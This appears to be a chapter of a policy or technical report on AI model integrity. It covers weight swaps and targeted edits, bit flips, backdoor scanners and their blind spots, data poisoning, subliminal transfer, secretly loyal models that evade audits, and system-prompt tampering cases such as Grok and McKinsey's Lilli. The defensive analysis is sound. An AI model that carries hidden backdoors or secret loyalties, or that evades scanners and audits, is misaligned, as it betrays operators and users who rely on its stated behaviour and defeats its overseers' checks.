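One recommended defence creates its own integrity problem. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' responses subtly so that the data is less useful, which in effect tampers with someone else's fine-tuning data. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who argued that as countermeasures improve, companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in the integrity of their models. But developers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A bank that sends a great many requests to a model it pays to use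 over the internet might get slightly worse answers and never find out. The developer would then be deliberately breaching service integrity as Zhou and colleagues define it.

### Replaced files and targeted edits

The simplest way to alter a model is to replace its weights file. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, calls this a model swap. The attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The best replacement would probably be the original with a little extra fine-tuning, because the file would have the same size and structure and the model would answer nearly every question as before. After a swap, tests of the original no longer support any safety claim about the model in use.

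Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums (hashes used to detect changes), signed checkpoints and provenance checks at each stage of development. Each stage needs checking because a signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Nevo described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, when attackers put a backdoor into a software company's update mechanism. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates from a supplier they trusted, and the attackers later installed malware in more than 200 of them. The attackers went undetected for about 14 months.

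An attacker can also edit the existing weights. Take the table *W* of 4,096 rows and columns from the LoRA example, and add the product of a single column *u* and a single row *vᵀ*:

*W′ = W + uvᵀ*.

For an input *x*, this part of the model now computes

*W′x = Wx + (v·x)u*.

*v·x* measures how closely the input lines up with *v*. If ordinary messages produce signals nearly perpendicular to *v*, then *v·x* is close to zero and the model behaves as it did before. If one topic or phrase produces a signal that lines up with *v*, the model adds a multiple of *u*, which can change the answer. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoors in image-generating models, includes an attack that inserts a backdoor by directly editing the weights of an existing adapter.

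Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless treat direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because, they say, such changes leave "clear forensic signatures". In one of their examples, pruning a model sets many of its weights to zero, and anyone can count the zeros. In the other, adding random noise makes the model worse at predicting text, so its loss (average prediction error) jumps above the value the developer logged for that checkpoint.

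They are right about both examples, but both cause general damage, which a targeted edit is designed to avoid. Suppose an edit affects one message in a million and raises the loss on those messages from 2 to 7. The average loss then rises by 5 × 10⁻⁶, too little to notice in a log that records three decimal places. The edit also adds no zeros, so counting them would not reveal it.

A hash makes direct tampering easy to detect if the developer recorded the right hash beforehand, the attacker couldn't replace that record, and somebody recomputes the hash before using the file. But many businesses convert weights to a more compact number format to save memory, which legitimately changes almost every number in the file. The original hash no longer applies to the converted file, and if someone slips in an edit during the conversion, the business will record the hash of the edited version as the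 correct one.

### Bit flips and hidden code

The bank can verify its weights file and still run altered weights, because the numbers can change after the machine has loaded them. Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row over and over can disturb its neighbours enough to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, an effect known as Rowhammer. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the weights, only a way to cause many reads of the memory next to them. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (2024) sketches an attack in which a malicious prompt could exploit a bug in a software library to cause the repeated reads, and the flipped bits lead the model to a wrong answer. The attack could also start from a cloud machine that the attacker shares with the victim.

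The damage from flipping a bit in a weight depends on which bit it is. A common format gives each weight 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and seven for the finer digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.504, which is unlikely to matter. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough that it can turn all of the model's output into nonsense.

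A model with 70 billion weights has about 1.1 trillion bits in this format, so a random flip will usually have no measurable effect. If the model does break down, customers will notice immediately and the bank can reload the weights from a verified file, so the failure mainly affects availability. A few well-chosen flips that leave the model fluent but change what it refuses are worse for safety claims. This is much harder to achieve, because the attacker has to know which bits matter and then find memory cells that will flip in the right places. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, repairs isolated flips, although the same survey lists ways to bypass it.

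Microsoft warns that an attacker can also hide malware in a model's files or metadata, so that loading the model runs the malware. Some file formats allow this because they can store instructions for rebuilding the model as well as its numerical weights. The bank's payment-checking code still works however the weights are altered, but malware on the same machine might switch that code off, read customers' messages or copy passwords. Ordinary malware scanners can look for the malicious code, and the bank can insist on a format that stores only numbers.

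| Alteration | Does a hash of the stored file reveal it? | Do ordinary tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | Yes, if the bank has the correct original hash | Only if the replacement behaves differently on the test questions |
| Pruning or random noise | Yes, on the same condition | Usually, because the model gets worse |
| Targeted edit | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not |
| Bit flips in memory | No, because the file hasn't changed | Yes if the model breaks down, otherwise perhaps not |
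| Malicious code in the file | Only if the attacker added it after the developer computed the hash | No, because the model itself can behave normally |

### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

A hash is useful only to someone who has a trustworthy original to compare with. A business that downloads a model from an unfamiliar uploader on a public repository has none, and then somebody has to examine the weights themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, presented a scanner for this purpose in February 2026. It needs only the model's files, and it looks for backdoors that respond to a fixed trigger phrase. (Their attackers put the backdoors in through poisoned fine-tuning data.) It works in four steps:

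1. The scanner prompts the model with the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different decoding settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, often with the trigger included.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together and picks out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
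3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score from what happens inside the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the question pay them little attention. The trigger also makes the output less random, since the model is now heading for the attacker's chosen response, and it makes the model's normal answer much less likely. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages

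*γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div*

over the questions, where the three terms measure these signs, the Greek letters are weights, and a low total is suspicious. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 (88%) that gave a fixed hostile reply to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test. These are good results, better than those of two earlier scanners on the same kinds of model, but 13 clean models is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of seeing none. In a repository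 with 100,000 models, even a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 clean models to investigate.

The scanner also has to be adapted to what the backdoor does. It can search for triggers without knowing this, but step 4 used similarity between answers for the fixed reply and a count of security flaws for the code. For a backdoor that made a bank's assistant recommend a certain investment, somebody would have to devise another measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger, and that they mainly tested fixed triggers. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a significant defensive result but notes that it comes with no formal guarantee.

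Other researchers have since found cases that the scanner misses. In a test reported in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), it flagged none of 18 models that behave badly when the user asks for a certain kind of task, with no special phrase needed. The text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, but there was no trigger string to find. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the method also doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position.

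*Localize-and-Detect* also reports a result that is probably more troubling, because it involves ordinary triggers. Two models responded to their triggers every time, yet the scanner extracted nothing useful from either. Their training had calculated the error only on the models' replies, not on the prompts that contained the triggers. This common fine-tuning setting does little to make a model memorise the trigger as text to generate, so an attacker might defeat the scanner's first step just by choosing it.

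Step 1 would also have little to find if the attacker had edited the weights directly, because there would be no poisoned examples for the model to remember. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal signals match those of the suspect model. Then they run both models on a wide range of other prompts and measure the remaining mismatch,

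*s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖*,

where *hₗʳ(x)* and *hₗˢ(x)* are the signals at layer *l* of the reference model and the suspect model. The reference model has learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has never seen the hidden behaviour, so the mismatch should be largest near the trigger.

In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Using a version of the score that compares only the direction of the signals, Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near-misses scored fewer than 4 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary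 ones, and near-misses scored about 4. The method also needs some prompts that are close to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand when they had another model write the test set. They expect any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, which seems likely for Harry Potter but less likely for a random string of characters. All the hidden behaviours they planted or borrowed came from training, so it is still unknown how well the method detects a backdoor that someone edited directly into the weights.

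## How can tampered fine-tuning data compromise a model that passes its tests?

An attacker can compromise a model without modifying its weights directly by planting bad training examples, a technique called data poisoning. The examples influence the weights during the developer's own training run, and the developer then hashes, signs and tests the result without knowing about the tampering.

Suppose someone wants the bank's assistant to quote the wrong overdraft fee. If 200 false records give the wrong fee and 5,000 true ones give the right fee, the two sets push the weights in opposite directions, and the model will probably learn the right fee. But if the 200 false records all contain an odd phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, the model can fit every record by learning the right fee as the general rule and the wrong fee as an exception for messages with that phrase. The true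 records don't correct the exception because none of them contains the phrase. The bank's tests don't contain it either, so the assistant quotes the right fee in every test.

### How many bad examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

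With repeats, this came to 72 models. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (roughly, the unpredictability) of each model's text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

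The fine-tuning result is closer to the bank's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, they added one that paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

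But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. We therefore have good evidence that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but much less that a few hundred web pages can compromise a finished commercial assistant.

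### Who can reach the data

Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to poison the text that developers collect for pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and in 2025 users could exploit this to bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider can't control whether the text passes the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it, or what the model learns from it.

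Private fine-tuning data is harder to reach, so the attacker usually has to be an insider or work for a supplier. Insiders can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less strictly, because they expect attacks to come from the web. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce much of the data, but add that few people have studied how practical this is.

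Some fine-tuning data comes from outsiders. If a developer trains on customers' ratings, strangers can prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate them highly. The bank's customers typed half of every conversation in its records, so they could insert a trigger phrase, but they would need an accomplice on the staff to write the bad reply.

### Backdoors and further safety training

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor planted through tampered fine-tuning data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in models and then applied the usual safety techniques. The backdoors could persist, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. This is to be expected, because safety training corrects bad behaviour that appears during training, and without the trigger there is none to correct. Adversarial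 training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to resist them, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models.

Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes could detect models of this kind. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's internal signals by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Lamerton and Roger say it is still an open question whether probes would work on models trained adversarially. Like the scanner for backdoored weights, probes also need access to the model's internals, which a business doesn't have if it only sends requests over the internet.

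Triggers have become harder to guess. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models that insert security flaws into code when the context suggests that they are working alongside other AI agents, such as a log full of agents' messages or a task that arrives through a message queue. One model was trained on a broad range of these clues, but not on five other kinds. When tested on those five, it inserted flaws 97.6% of the time according to one checker and 66% according to Bandit, a security scanner. In a replication with a different model, the rate was 100% for unfamiliar clues and zero when the model worked alone, so a developer who tested it only by itself would miss the flaws.

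### Poison that looks harmless

In a typical backdoor dataset, some records visibly pair a strange phrase with a bad answer, but several newer attacks use data that contains no such records.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered what they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment in roughly this form:

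1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that refers to cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now says "cat" much more often.

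Blank and colleagues explain this by looking at the model's internal signals. If *h(s, x)* is the signal for system prompt *s* and message *x*, the cat prompt shifts it on average by

*v = mean over x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]*.

The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. By learning to imitate those numbers, the student learns nearly the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. This would also explain why the trick usually fails between different models, since each represents concepts along its own directions.

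The threat depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the adapter, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At one adapter size, a student trained under the default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under that prompt but only 13% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 9%. They conclude that it is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. These findings offer the bank little reassurance, because it trains a small adapter and may well use the same system prompt in training and in service. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. It notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of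 examples, so an attacker would probably have to supply most of the bank's dataset.

#### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to ordinary questions and answers. They gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it concisely answer questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns (such as "British" or "sterling") or in which another model detected the slightest positive sentiment. The remaining answers look dull. For example, the answer to "Explain what an API is" is "A software intermediary."

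They then fine-tuned other models on this data and asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, but the poisoned ones often did, even when teacher and student came from different companies. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. In one of the strictest, they gave a filtering model a full description of the attack and its target. In another, they had a model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from a Gemma teacher.

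| Target | Random 10% of data removed | Fully informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Filters based on odd word frequencies and filters based on a language model each caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples about as often. A classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack when the target was Stalin, but not for any of the other three targets. Nobody yet knows which features of the text carry the sentiment.

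These results come mainly from experiments in which the attacker wrote the whole dataset. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, Phantom Transfer depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples among 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 among 10,000. A single dishonest worker would therefore struggle to carry out the attack, but a supplier who delivered the entire dataset could. The planted behaviour was also only a preference, and direct questions about the model's favourite things exposed it. A judging model flagged something suspicious in every such test, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered enthusiasm for Catholicism.

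#### Inductive backdoors

As Banerjee and Aarne describe it, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that a model can infer a backdoor from its training data even if neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears there. In a hypothetical case, false records show an assistant being slightly careless in 2022, more careless in 2023, and more careless again in 2024. A model that picks up the trend might be reckless when a message mentions 2026, although no record contains that year or anything reckless. One of the paper's actual datasets consisted of facts about Hitler, and training on it led the model to adopt Hitler's persona.

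Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique that detects this kind of tampered fine-tuning data. Draganov and colleagues later tested two of Betley's datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A filtering model caught all of the poison in both, but only after they had told it what to look for. A count of unusual words caught all of the Hitler data and none of the data about Israeli dishes. Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion still roughly holds for a bank that doesn't know what an attacker wants.

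### Secret loyalties

The attacks described so far each plant one fixed reaction, but a secret loyalty is broader. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor, or principal, could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk, because they could order their AI systems to make each new generation of models loyal too.

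Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first kind, a user with extreme views considered an act, such as sabotage, that would help a certain politician, and the assistant encouraged it. In the second, the user showed no such views, and in the third, the act would have helped a different politician. The assistant refused in both.

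The finished models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations of the first kind, and in at most 2.5% of the others. The refusals in the training data helped make the loyalty hard to find. A model trained without them wrongly encouraged the user in 22% of conversations where the user's views were missing and 19% of those about the wrong politician. Exemplary refusals throughout a dataset are therefore not evidence that it is free of tampering.

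Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by conversation alone, with five techniques that included asking direct questions and writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to continue. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty detected it in 0% of attempts, and also knowing what kind of user triggered it did not improve the result. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An automated auditor with full information got loyal behaviour from the trained models in 40 to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor would have to test many names and compare the results before concluding anything.

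However, the attack needed a lot of data and was fragile. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the whole file of about 60,000. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, the models still showed the loyalty in 56 to 65% of test conversations like those in training, but in at most 3% of the automated auditor's conversations. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists the principal's ability to train a loyalty into a model as one of three conditions for catastrophic harm, and these models only partly meet it.

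Reading the data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it gave the top rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The poison was blatant because it encouraged political violence, and Lamerton and Roger expect subtler methods to evade this kind of monitoring.

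### How accurate a filter has to be

If *n* poisoned tokens have to reach the training run and a filter catches a share *t* of the poison, the attacker must supply

*n / (1 − t)*.

Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need to get past a filter. They start with 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poisoned data, the attacker needs 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That would be 0.00029% of the training data for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total. With a 99% filter, the attacker would need 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the training data.

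The arithmetic is correct, but the percentages make the attack sound easier than it is. The attacker has to produce 250,000 documents instead of 250, and the size of the rest of the corpus doesn't make them any quicker to write. The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- **Scale.** The imaginary model is nearly 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained.
- **Stage.** Their 250 documents planted a backdoor in first training. It has to survive all later training, and the number needn't carry over to fine-tuning or to training on reward signals.
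- **Behaviour.** The 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish. Something more complicated may take far more, as it did for Lamerton and Roger.
- **Independent misses.** A filter that recognises a trigger phrase may catch every document containing it, and an attacker who knows the filter may get them all through.
- **No false alarms.** Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that real filters also discard harmless text. At 1,150 tokens per document, the corpus has about 87 billion documents. If the filter wrongly discarded 0.1% of them, it would throw out 87 million harmless documents along with the 250,000 poisoned ones, so only about one discard in 350 would be poison.

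(The document length is also too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the final figure to 0.00042%. This hardly affects the argument.)

For a small private dataset, the same formula favours the defender. Suppose the bank has 50,000 records and an attacker needs 250 bad ones to get through. The attacker would have to submit 250,000 records against a 99.9% filter, five times the size of the dataset, and 25,000 against a 99% filter. But the catch rate *t* depends on the attack. For Phantom Transfer it was at most about 6%, so the attacker needs at most about 1.06 times as much poison as with no filter.

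### Controls on the dataset

Filters can't detect every kind of poison, so the bank also has to control who can add or change records in the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the controls below.

| Control | Attack that it answers | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, with regular checks of the hashes | Someone edits records after the bank has stored them | Records that were false when they arrived |
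| Approval of every change by two people | One insider alters the dataset | Two insiders who collude, or a second person who approves without looking |
| A log of every filter and transformation | Someone adds poison while cleaning or reformatting the data | The attack itself, because the log mostly helps investigators afterwards |
| Labels that record which model wrote each artificial record | Subliminal learning from a copy of the same model | Phantom Transfer, which works between different models; a supplier who lies about the source |
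| Known bad samples that the filter ought to catch | Someone replaces or weakens the filter | Poison that the proper filter would have missed too |

None of these controls reveals that a supplier's data was already poisoned when it arrived. For outside data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping records of everyone who has handled it, but they say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove their data is sound. The experiments suggest that splitting an order among several suppliers is a cheap precaution. Phantom Transfer depends on the share of the data that the attacker controls, so a bank that buys from five suppliers makes the attack harder for any one of them. This does little against a fixed-phrase backdoor, which depends on the number of bad examples, but filters are much better at catching that kind of attack.

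Draganov and colleagues recommend combining source records with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model. The bank also has to know that the training run used the approved dataset, which proofs of how a model was fine-tuned are meant to show.

### Records that leak through the model

Fine-tuning data also needs to be kept confidential, and restricting access to the files isn't enough, because fine-tuned models can reproduce their training examples. The company that supplied the model can make such leaks much worse by compromising the integrity of the weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the provider of an open model can train a backdoor into it before release and later use that backdoor to extract a customer's private fine-tuning data. The provider only needs to send messages to the fine-tuned model and read the replies. The researchers tested the attack on four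 popular open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. If the bank's developer did this, checking the hash and signature on the weights wouldn't reveal it.

The most dependable defence is to remove names, account numbers and addresses before fine-tuning, since a model can't reproduce details it was never trained on. This also means that staff who check the records for poisoning see less about the customers. The bank can add a filter that blocks any answer matching a stored record word for word, but a paraphrase would get through. Removing names doesn't help much when other details identify the customer. For example, a customer's question about what to do with a lottery win might identify her if the local paper had reported the win.

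## What happens when a system prompt is altered or leaked?

Changing the system prompt takes effect faster than poisoning the fine-tuning data and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Anyone who can edit the file or database entry where the prompt is stored can change it, and the model will usually follow the new instructions because developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's input.

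### Why the system prompt outranks the user

Without a ranking of instructions, a customer could cancel the bank's rules just by asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company therefore gives every instruction an authority level, and its models are supposed to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that in the current version, OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models give directions within those limits, and users give directions within the limits set by both.

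Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, state the rule precisely. Each message has a role, and the roles have a fixed order:

system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool.

On OpenAI's own services, OpenAI writes the system message and the business writes the developer message. Tool messages contain search results and other outside material. (The bank runs its own copy of a model, so it can write the top message itself.) Let *B₀* be the set of all possible answers, and *Cᵢ* the set of answers that satisfy the instructions from role *i*, counting from the top. Then

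*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if at least one answer is in both sets, and *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁* otherwise.

Suppose the bank's prompt forbids investment advice. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it answers in Spanish. If she asks which fund to buy, it can't follow both, so it follows the prompt and doesn't recommend a fund.

Under this rule the set of permitted answers can only shrink. If somebody adds a line to the top message that forbids any mention of the complaints procedure, nothing a customer types can bring those answers back. The prompt is therefore as powerful as a configuration file that only an administrator should be able to edit. But unlike an operating system, which checks who is editing such a file, a model cannot check who wrote its prompt. The text gets its authority from its position in the sequence, and the bank's software puts whatever is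 in the prompt file there.

Models don't always follow the rule. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacking model kept rewriting its messages to find ones that worked. GPT-5-Mini's success rate against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Another 2026 study, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, found that a model can still give the user's request too much weight internally and so follow an unsafe request.

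A system prompt therefore does not reliably constrain users. Someone who can edit the prompt is in a much better position than a user to control the model, because training a model to obey its system prompt also makes it better at obeying a forged one.

### Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to eWeek, he also said the code reviewers had missed it.

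The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone at xAI edited the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, video games and HBO. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the answer, because chatbots normally vary their replies and Grok's were nearly identical.

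xAI said that the edit had circumvented its existing review process. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, made three promises:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review;
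- to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI didn't name the employee or explain how the edit had got past the reviewers.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code that feeds Grok had accidentally added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. xAI removed lines one at a time and blamed three that together led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X.

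The model was the same, but its prompt now included eleven old instructions. According to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's longer statement, the company normally tests the model alone and then with its specialised prompt and tools. Those tests used a prompt without the old instructions, so they didn't cover the system that was actually running. The promise to review prompt edits didn't help either, because the mistake was in the code that assembled the prompt.

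There may have been a second cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The worst posts came hours after the faulty update, which favours xAI's explanation, but the deliberate instruction may well have made them worse.

### Claude Code and McKinsey's Lilli in 2026

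A prompt change can also pass internal tests and still make a system worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers under 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problem. After users complained that the tool had got worse, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes two unrelated faults that had made the cause harder to find. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's prompt.

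That was an honest mistake by people with permission to edit the prompt. At the consulting firm McKinsey, outsiders could have edited the prompts. In February 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the assistant that McKinsey's consultants use. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of the system's entry points required no login. One of them passed part of a search request to the database as if it were a command, and within two hours the agent could read and write the whole database. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, 95 of them according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

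CodeWall reported no change to any prompt, and McKinsey closed the entry points the day after CodeWall alerted it. McKinsey also said that outside investigators had found no evidence that anyone had compromised client data, according to ig.technology. Administrators can set a database to record every write, so a rewritten prompt can leave a trace in the logs, although CodeWall, which has a product to sell, argues that it leaves none. McKinsey's basic mistake is easy to repeat. It kept the prompts in the same database that the search program needed to write to, so a flaw in the search feature could let an attacker rewrite the assistant's rules.

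### Replacing the prompt on purpose

The prompt tampering in the Grok incidents was easy to notice because Grok posts its answers in public, and a reply about South Africa under a photo of a dog is obviously wrong. Tampering would be harder to notice in the bank's assistant, which talks to one customer at a time. If an attacker added an instruction to mention a certain bond whenever somebody asks about savings, each customer would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with.

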